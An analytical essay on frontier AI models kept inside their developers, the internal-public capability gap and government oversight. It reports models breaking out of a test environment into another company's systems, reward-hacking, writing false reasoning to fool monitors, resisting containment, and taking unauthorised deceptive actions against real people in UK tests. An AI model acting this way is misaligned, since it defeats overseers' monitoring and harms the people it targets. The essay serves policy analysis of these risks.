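# Keeping frontier AI models inside their developers: how it hides national AI progress and what that does to the risk of attack

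## What is internal deployment, and why does it hide a country's progress?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and they usually use a new model themselves before they sell it to anyone. This practice, called internal deployment, means using a model for real work inside the company that built it without offering it to outsiders. While a model is deployed only internally, the best AI in a country is better than anything its public or a foreign government can try. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model in internal use and the best one available to the public, measured in months or in test results.

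*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, describes internal deployment in terms of the system, who may use it and what they use it for. The system may run with lighter safeguards than a product would, for instance as a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request. Access may extend to the whole company, chosen teams or a few executives, and increasingly to other AI systems. Uses range from small tasks for an employee to whole projects that the system takes over as a virtual worker. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish very little about this, so much of their account is informed guesswork.

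Internal deployment differs from training, during which the company is still building the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) draws the line where a system starts performing tasks and producing value. Internal deployment also differs from safety testing before release, in which staff and invited specialists measure what the model can do. Engineers may already rely on a model before this testing is finished. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models) criticises industry safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release even though internal use carries its own dangers. Deployment becomes external once selected customers have access, even if the general public never gets the model.

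Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing sensitive work inside the developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also buy it. That suits a regulator who worries about accidents. The narrower definition works better for judging what a rival knows, because a rival can buy and test a model that is on sale. But the narrower definition overlooks that a developer may run a released model with more computing power and fewer restrictions than any customer gets, in which case the product shows only part of what the company has.

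### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the company wrote about it several times before releasing it on 3 September 2026.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI training, at its Stargate site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During training, only the company's own staff can observe the model. Outsiders may see an external trace, which is any outside sign of what a developer has internally, such as a site's power use. But they can learn little from a busy data centre about how capable the resulting model will be, and they can't tell from it when work stops. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning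 (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release.

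OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes an alignment check (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment and then wider availability to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI says the internal rollout happened "weeks before launch" and that its marketing and developer teams used Astra to turn three hours of camera footage into a promotional video. Marketing staff were therefore working with a model that a foreign intelligence service could only read about, unless it had stolen a copy.

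Limited access came next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group included the US government; OpenAI would not name the other members. Two days later, a limited set of organisations got the model, with paying customers to follow within days. Once paying customers had access, a rival state could buy a subscription and run its own tests, though not on the full cyber capability.

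These stages overlap. On 28 August, before Astra was on sale, OpenAI resumed a large training run as part of its work on future versions of the model. A release therefore closes the gap only briefly, if at all. Some models never reach public release. Forlini mentions another unreleased model, never publicly named, which played a key role in the Hugging Face breach and which OpenAI has since deactivated. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, then released it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. By then it had been in internal use for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

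### Why a private model counts as national progress

A government does not own these models, but it can get access to them sooner than a rival government can, by contract or invitation. Stix and colleagues also mention that companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control.

Cyber operations are the most immediate use. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. An intelligence service could keep such a flaw secret instead of having it patched, and use it to get into foreign networks. Code-breaking is a more speculative use. Much encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI introduced Astra with ten solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems. A model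 that good at mathematics is an obvious one to try on ciphers. Either use would be a clandestine capability, which loses much of its value once an adversary knows of it, because the adversary can then patch the flaw or change the cipher.

Anthropic's safety policy has a category for AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, possibly causing "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this category. A model could qualify without being released publicly, and a weapons laboratory with private access to it would gain as much as if it were a public product.

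AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls these models America's "greatest technological advantage" but also a serious vulnerability, since a rival that steals one also gains the lead. That seems right, and it means a private model adds to a country's strength only if the state can use it and others cannot.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research, which means using AI models to develop new ones, matters more for a country's lead than any other internal use. The internal model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data. This work results in a better model, which the company then uses for the same tasks, and the cycle repeats.

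Stix and colleagues work through an example. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, roughly the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing, improves threefold a year. After *t* years it stands at *E*₀ × 3^*t*, where *E*₀ is the starting level. Now suppose an internal AI raises the yearly factor to nine. The developer matches a year of the old progress when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = 0.5, or six months. (They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but only the yearly factor triples. The speed doubles. A true tripling of speed would mean a factor of 27 a year, and would cut the year to four months.)

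If two countries start level and only one has such an AI, a year later that country stands at 9*E*₀ and the other at 3*E*₀. At its own pace, the slower country would need another year to reach 9*E*₀. The leading country could do this without selling anything or building much. The gains come from software, so they may arrive without the new data centres that have so far alerted outsiders.

It is less clear how much of this already happens. Kwon and Casper note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI writes about 90 percent of the company's code, and Charnock and colleagues cite an average fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one, the same doubling of speed as in the Apollo Research example. Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been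 for any earlier model. The productivity gains are compatible with the conclusion if faster engineers still have to wait for chips and experiments. The trend is still clearly toward more automation. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising, and the company is aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

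### What the silence hides, and from whom

A rival state wants to know how strong the other country's AI is and how fast it is improving. The models on sale show only the minimum strength. Secrecy about unreleased models hides the size of the country's lead, how fast it is growing, and any military or intelligence use of it.

Rival companies care about a developer's methods and timing. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the share of computing power a developer gives to internal models would be informative, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up their own automated research. A developer that stays silent is mostly keeping commercial information from its rivals, namely what its next product is and how it was made.

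When a company keeps a model internal, the public gets less warning of what it can do. METR gives the example of a private image generator that can produce convincing photographs of anything. People who don't know it exists are easier to fool because they haven't learned to distrust pictures. People also can't object to the risks a company is taking on their behalf if they don't know about the model.

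Unlike other outsiders, the home government could in principle ask companies about their internal models, but it has relied heavily on what they choose to tell it. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, but AI Frontiers described its evaluations in 2025 as voluntary and urged it to start them earlier in development. A newer executive order, 14409, sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. When companies don't disclose a model, their government can misjudge its own country's position and can hardly reassure a rival about that model.

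The concealment in the cases above is largely a by-product of company decisions and requires no national policy of secrecy. Developers want time for safety testing. Stix and colleagues argue that they also have reason to keep models that can automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest labour, away from competitors, because the leader may take the whole market. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they limited Astra and Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse. In deliberate national concealment, by contrast, a government would classify a model's existence or tell its developer to keep quiet so that rivals underestimate the country.

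A company discloses its progress when doing so suits the company, even if its government would prefer secrecy. A strategist who wanted to hide a cyberweapon would be unlikely to have approved OpenAI's post of 7 August. A company may also stay silent when its government would rather calm a nervous rival. Foreign governments can't easily tell whether a silence is commercial discretion or state secrecy, and may well assume it is state secrecy.

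### Nothing to react to, or the worst to assume

A preventive attack is military action or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A pre-emptive attack is one made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Sabotage is covert or limited action, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, that damages a rival's project short of open war. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence scheme proposed in 2025, states would discourage one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, expect hostile states to try to steal or sabotage internal models. AI Frontiers adds that damage to a model that trains other models could carry over to the models it trains.

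One argument is that keeping such models private makes an attack less likely, because it gives a rival nothing to react to. Governments seldom risk a preventive attack without a clear sign that something is under way. The detection probability is the chance that a rival receives such a sign of a real build-up, and internal deployment lowers it because there is no launch to alarm anyone. Secrecy also keeps a saboteur from knowing which project to hit. METR, which wants more openness, concedes that secrecy about a model gives some "security through obscurity". By the time the rival finds out, the lead may be too large for an attack to undo.

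The opposite answer is that concealment makes the rival assume the worst. American companies say they hold models back, so foreign governments know about the practice. A rival that cannot tell how capable those models are may turn to worst-case planning, preparing for the most dangerous capability the other side might plausibly have rather than the most likely one. If the rival also believes that automated AI research can turn a small lead into a permanent one, it will see waiting for proof as reckless. And if a hidden model is discovered, the rival learns of the whole advance at once, with little time to think.

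Secrecy could affect the same rival in both ways, keeping things calm for months and then making the eventual discovery more dangerous. Hiding the evidence protects the leading country if its rival would attack only on clear evidence, but a developer's silence may provoke an attack if the rival would act on suspicion alone.

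## How far ahead of public models are the ones kept inside?

How much of a developer's progress rivals fail to see depends on how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. OpenAI gave a rare direct comparison on 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A newer internal model solved up to almost 48 percent of a selected set of open mathematical problems, nearly three times Astra's best score, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题*, 2026).

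The gap is harder to state in months. Some models went on sale between five weeks and six months after their developers had them working, and others have still not been released. The best evidence is a series of mathematical results dated by the companies or their staff.

### From the 2025 olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The next well-dated case is from July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-5, a few weeks later. In AI Frontiers at the end of August, Acharya and Delaney expected the olympiad model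 to stay inside OpenAI for months. Yicai reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a model of that standard available to the public by 28 November, so the gap was at most about four months.

With Astra the delay was shorter. Around 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of proofs it credited to "our system". One proof answered a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when the players face many copies of it at once. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and it hadn't got far. This was a single informal attempt, but it is the nearest thing to an outsider's before-and-after test. The system was probably Astra, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists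 quantum complexity among the fields where OpenAI credits Astra with new results. Paying customers got Astra in early September, about five weeks after the proofs came out.

By then OpenAI had a better model in-house. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two of the seven had been solved, and set its internal model to work on all those still open. According to the company's dates, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model's agents found on 5 September that smooth motion can break down, 88 hours after the first agent started. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026),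 came three days later and called the model "significantly more capable" than Astra.

This proof doesn't measure the model alone, because around 10,000 agents worked on it together, far more than an ordinary customer could pay for. There is also a dispute about what the model had seen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison recounts that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and he says he got no answer about training. The two had made their own breakthrough on 15 August, after almost a year of work with Claude and Codex. So experts could get a long way with public models, though much more slowly, but Alpöge may also have had unreleased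 versions of Claude.

OpenAI's next batch of results is stronger evidence that the model itself was better. On 6 October it released many more proofs from the internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and reported that the average result had taken about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Customers can buy that much computing, but they did not have access to the model, which OpenAI said it was still working to release.

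Anthropic's unreleased models produced comparable results. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

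In October both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis is that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* greater than zero. An internal Claude model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model did this on 16 October, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Anthropic posted the paper on 27 October, one day after OpenAI published a refutation from its own internal model. The companies reached the result independently and within days of each other, which suggests that their hidden models were about equally capable.

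OpenAI's release of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had obtained the proof on 18 October and a computer-checked version the next day.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Alpöge found it with Claude late on November 15 and announced it on November 20, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He used an unreleased research version. The proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the 3-SAT result, because Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and their work ran to more than 250,000 pages. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

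Famous results do not always come from models kept inside their developers. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in July, came from Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic's commercial line.

### What the delays can and cannot measure

| Result | Developer had it by | Disclosed | Outsiders could use an equal model | Gap as of 5 December 2026 |
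|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | By 28 November 2025 | About 4 months at most |
| Ten proofs (OpenAI, probably Astra) | About 1 August 2026 | About 1 August | Early September | About 5 weeks |
| Bound on Riemann zeros (Anthropic) | 10 August | 10 August | None confirmed | Almost 4 months, still open |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 5 September | 8 September | None confirmed | 3 months, still open |
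| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | 16 October | 27 October | None confirmed | 7 weeks, still open |
| Local smoothing (OpenAI) | 18 October | 26 October | None confirmed | 7 weeks, still open |
| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | 15 November | 20 November | None confirmed | Almost 3 weeks, still open |

A gap marked as open may have closed. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. If it matches the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, the gap lasted between two and three months. Outsiders can't test this by giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same problem, because the proof is now public and the model may have learned it in training.

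Each of the four autumn results was disclosed three to eleven days after its discovery. A foreign government therefore heard about each one within two weeks, but still had no way to test the models.

The starting dates are probably too late. Each is the date a model solved a problem, but the model may have been able to solve it weeks before anyone asked. OpenAI, for example, tried the Millennium problems only after hearing a rumour. So the real gaps are probably longer than those in the table, and a developer may not know everything its own model can do.

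The larger difficulty is that companies choose what to show. They announce successes, as when OpenAI's model attempted every open Millennium problem in September and the company announced a solution to one. They also have good reasons to pick mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and publishing one seldom harms anybody. They are more careful about sharing ways to break into networks, which is why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, or the mathematical flaws in encryption methods that Anthropic reports Claude can now find. So the table can establish a hidden lead of some months in mathematics, but it gives no dates for the abilities that a rival's armed forces would care about most, and it can't include any capability that a company never mentions.

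### What employees told Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

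Staff and outside researchers are therefore debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some also want to stop training new models. One option is for developers to keep the model internal and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit without direct access to the model, and rivals could not test it.

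An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It added that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and cited delays in training a recent model while it improved security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the unreleased models are much stronger.

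The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Employees who fear that executives will put profit before safety also have a motive to stress how alarming the models are. But OpenAI's own comparison from September and the proofs also indicate a large gap, so that claim is well supported, although the evidence doesn't establish the gap's exact size.

### Why a developer would keep a model inside

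In August and September 2025, before most of this had happened, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before; most of the others were academics. The central question was whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies would do some of both.

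These are opinions from a small, non-random sample, and only one in seven of those invited took part. The researchers used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. Its abstract also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected advanced coding and research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use". More people may have agreed with this because it is a weaker prediction than full withholding.

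The wish to keep a research advantage over competitors came up most often, in 12 of the 25 interviews. AI Frontiers gives the early example of Google, whose engineers had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's private data and unavailable to anyone outside.

This motive grows as models do more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that research goes a quarter faster. Even so, such a steep rise in six months gives a developer much more to lose by sharing its models.

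If research speeds up, a gap of the same length hides more progress. At the threefold yearly improvement in Stix and colleagues' example, three months of unreleased progress multiply algorithmic efficiency by 3^0.25, or about 1.3. At the ninefold rate, they multiply it by 9^0.25, or about 1.7. A rival that knew the gap was still three months would underestimate the lead if it assumed the old pace.

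In ten interviews, people mentioned what companies give up to serve customers. Chips that answer the public's questions can't run experiments at the same time. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. On those figures, a company should sell access only if customers pay more than ten times what the computing costs.

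Another worry is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Anyone with enough access to those answers can attempt it. In six interviews, participants raised this or the wider danger of capabilities spreading to people who would misuse them. If companies kept their largest models private and sold only smaller versions they had distilled themselves, as one PhD student predicted, customers would be testing deliberately reduced copies.

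The safety problems Mills describes begin with reinforcement learning. A model that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and it gets better at cheating as it gets more capable. Developers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning, and according to Mills's sources, some write a false version to satisfy their monitors. These problems are a good reason not to sell a model, but they don't justify continuing to use it internally, as Anthropic partly conceded in its reply to Axios. A company that withholds a model from sale but keeps using it presumably has one of the other motives too.

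A government may also ask a developer to delay or restrict a release, for instance after reviewing the model. The government may still have access to a model withheld in this way. Field and colleagues note that when their participants spoke of internal models, they meant models closed to the public and customers, but not necessarily to government agencies.

### Why a developer would release it anyway

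The main pressure to release models is financial, and it came up in ten interviews. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that holding a model back is expensive for companies that "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, having raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November. If one company withholds its best model while a competitor sells a similar one, customers will go to the competitor. Customers may also find uses that a developer would miss, since they know much more about medicine or engineering than AI companies do.

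Recruitment and prestige also favour openness. AI Frontiers warns that strict security, such as networks cut off from the internet, could put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Researchers want credit for their work, and the Riemann proof shows how much that can affect when they publish. On the night of the discovery, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Alpöge messaged the company's chief executive to ask about announcing it. He published the day after the debut, calling the timing "horrible" but saying he could not bear to wait longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that anyone considered what a foreign government might conclude.

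Leaks limit how long a company can keep quiet. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough on 15 August, and just over two weeks later rumours of solved problems prompted OpenAI to start its own attempt. Such leaks came up in three of the 25 interviews, whether through staff changing jobs, spying, or someone else making the same discovery.

Companies can relieve most of these pressures without releasing the model. Publishing a proof brings prestige and helps with recruitment, and selling a weaker version brings in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic did both in autumn 2026, selling strong models while keeping stronger ones. The six participants who predicted neither full release nor full withholding have been the most accurate so far.

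### Chinese models and the size of the lead

Leading Chinese developers often publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. DeepSeek did this with its olympiad model. Outsiders can then test the model thoroughly, and the developer's only remaining advantage with that model is computing power.

A company can publish one model's weights while it trains or uses a better one, or publish a distilled version and keep the original. DeepSeek's release shows that the company had an olympiad-level model by late November 2025, but its staff may have had one months earlier. Chinese companies may hold back less, though this rests on one person's impression in 2025. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that the companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to earn money with AI, which would make keeping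 a model inside for research less attractive.

The uncertainty matters because a country's lead depends on the hidden models of both sides. Suppose that American public models are *L* months ahead of Chinese public models, and that internal models are ahead of public ones by *g*ᵤ months in the United States and *g*꜀ months in China. The real American lead is then *L* + *g*ᵤ − *g*꜀. In a hypothetical example, if *L* is six months, American companies hold back four months of progress and Chinese companies hold back one, the United States is nine months ahead. If Chinese companies instead hold back ten months, the United States has no lead. Testing publicly available models can establish *L*, but not *g*ᵤ or *g*꜀.

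## What does a developer's own government know?

The US government can't find out *g*꜀, the distance between China's internal and public models, by asking Chinese companies. It could find out *g*ᵤ by asking American companies, several of which have agreed to let officials test their models. How much it has learned depends on when officials see a model and whether they also see models the company never plans to sell. Two agencies do most of this work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has publicly announced agreements with the companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks, works mostly in secret.

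### Testing by agreement

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes tests of models before public release. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, so officials may see abilities that customers never would.

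By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". This is the best public evidence that American officials have seen part of the gap between internal and public models. But an unreleased model may be a week from launch, or its developer may never intend to release it, and NIST did not say which kind CAISI tested. Companies also choose which models to submit, so the evaluations may have covered every important internal model or missed the best one.

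CAISI has published some of its findings, including comparisons of Chinese and American models. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. He asked them to allow the research to be published where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, the government has been making it harder for others to learn what it knows.

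### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

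The order covers models based on their cyber capability and times the review by their planned release. A developer can ask the NSA to assess a model still under development, even one it never intends to sell. But the 30 days are counted back from a release, and a model that will stay inside the company has no release date. Its developer could volunteer it anyway, though the order gives the developer no reason to.

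Even when a model does come out, the government sees only the end of its internal use. If a company uses a model for four months before sharing it with partners, a 30-day review does not cover roughly the first three months, when the model may already have helped to build its successor. The classified tests also measure hacking, so officials would learn little from them about how much a model speeds up a company's research.

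Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn its result. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a company can refuse only the later step of handing over access. His objection is fair for models on sale, which the NSA can test much as any customer could. But the agency can't test an internal model until the developer cooperates, unless it gets in some other way, so even the compulsory part of the order depends on the company's consent for the models that matter most here.

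### A framework that companies had to memorise

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement in detail. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the companies came to discuss it the next day. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

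The framework's text is not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it to everyone. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final version and were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One of the article's sources summed up the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies they would know when they were making one.

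Outsiders know about the framework's contents from anonymous people who attended or heard about the meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They add that neither of the last two terms has a clear definition. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people who said that open-weight models are exempt. Officials from several agencies share the review.

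Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible and to leave out early versions. There is a practical case for this, since customers will get the nearly finished model, but it means the government asked to see less of the hidden gap than its own order allowed. A model that will never be released doesn't seem to fit the framework at all.

The framework may restrict internal use during the 30 days. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" in that period, and that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. That is plausible, but the word could also mean government employees handling the model at a secure site, and neither report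 reproduces the framework's wording.

OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra in the weeks before its release in early September, a month after the White House finished the framework. If Astra went through a full 30-day review, which nobody has confirmed, ordinary staff could probably use it for at least part of that time despite the restriction. A strict rule would give companies a reason to submit models late or not at all, because their researchers would lose a useful model for a month only if the company submitted it.

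### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) presents this as a wish for access to models across the commercial market. Taken literally, his statement would also include models that no customer will ever use, and the NSA's own interest would be enough to lead it to examine them. But Kosiba did not say whether any developer had shared an unreleased model. Defense One explains that "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security.

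The NSA also uses these models for its own work. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency has been experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. But access isn't guaranteed, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

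### A secret regulator?

The strongest claim about official knowledge, and the hardest to check, comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reported for Axios on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

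Two cases from June make this believable, although it seems to conflict with an order that forbids mandatory approval. The administration used export-control law to take Anthropic's Fable off the market after its release, a step that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises as arbitrary and unconnected to any formal testing. OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two cases as proof that the order had created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework voluntary "in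 name only".

A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said companies cooperate for a simpler reason, to stay in the government's "good graces". A company that refuses a voluntary request has to consider what else the government could do to it. The Pentagon has already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

VandeHei names no models, dates or sources for the rejections. His "several models" may include Fable and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about, or may be entirely different ones. It's also unclear whether "rejected" means officials blocked a release or merely asked for changes, what legal authority they used, and whether the NSA or another part of the administration decided. The report is good evidence that officials look at more unreleased models than they admit, but only weakly suggests that they see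 all of them.

Pressure of this kind works best on a company that wants to launch something. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't need permission and may go unnoticed. The one known exception is in cryptography, where VandeHei reports that the administration asked companies to pause internal research. It knew to ask because the companies had voluntarily disclosed their progress.

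### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand them. In 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Nolan describes tests from July 2026 in which the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

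An ordinary customer could not have run that test, so the institute evidently gets privileged access. But GPT-5.6 had already gone to selected organisations in late June, so the July tests don't show that the institute sees models in purely internal use. Britain also depends on companies that are mostly American. It is unclear whether any foreign government will count as a trusted partner under the new US framework, and the British government did not answer when Axios asked for comment for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

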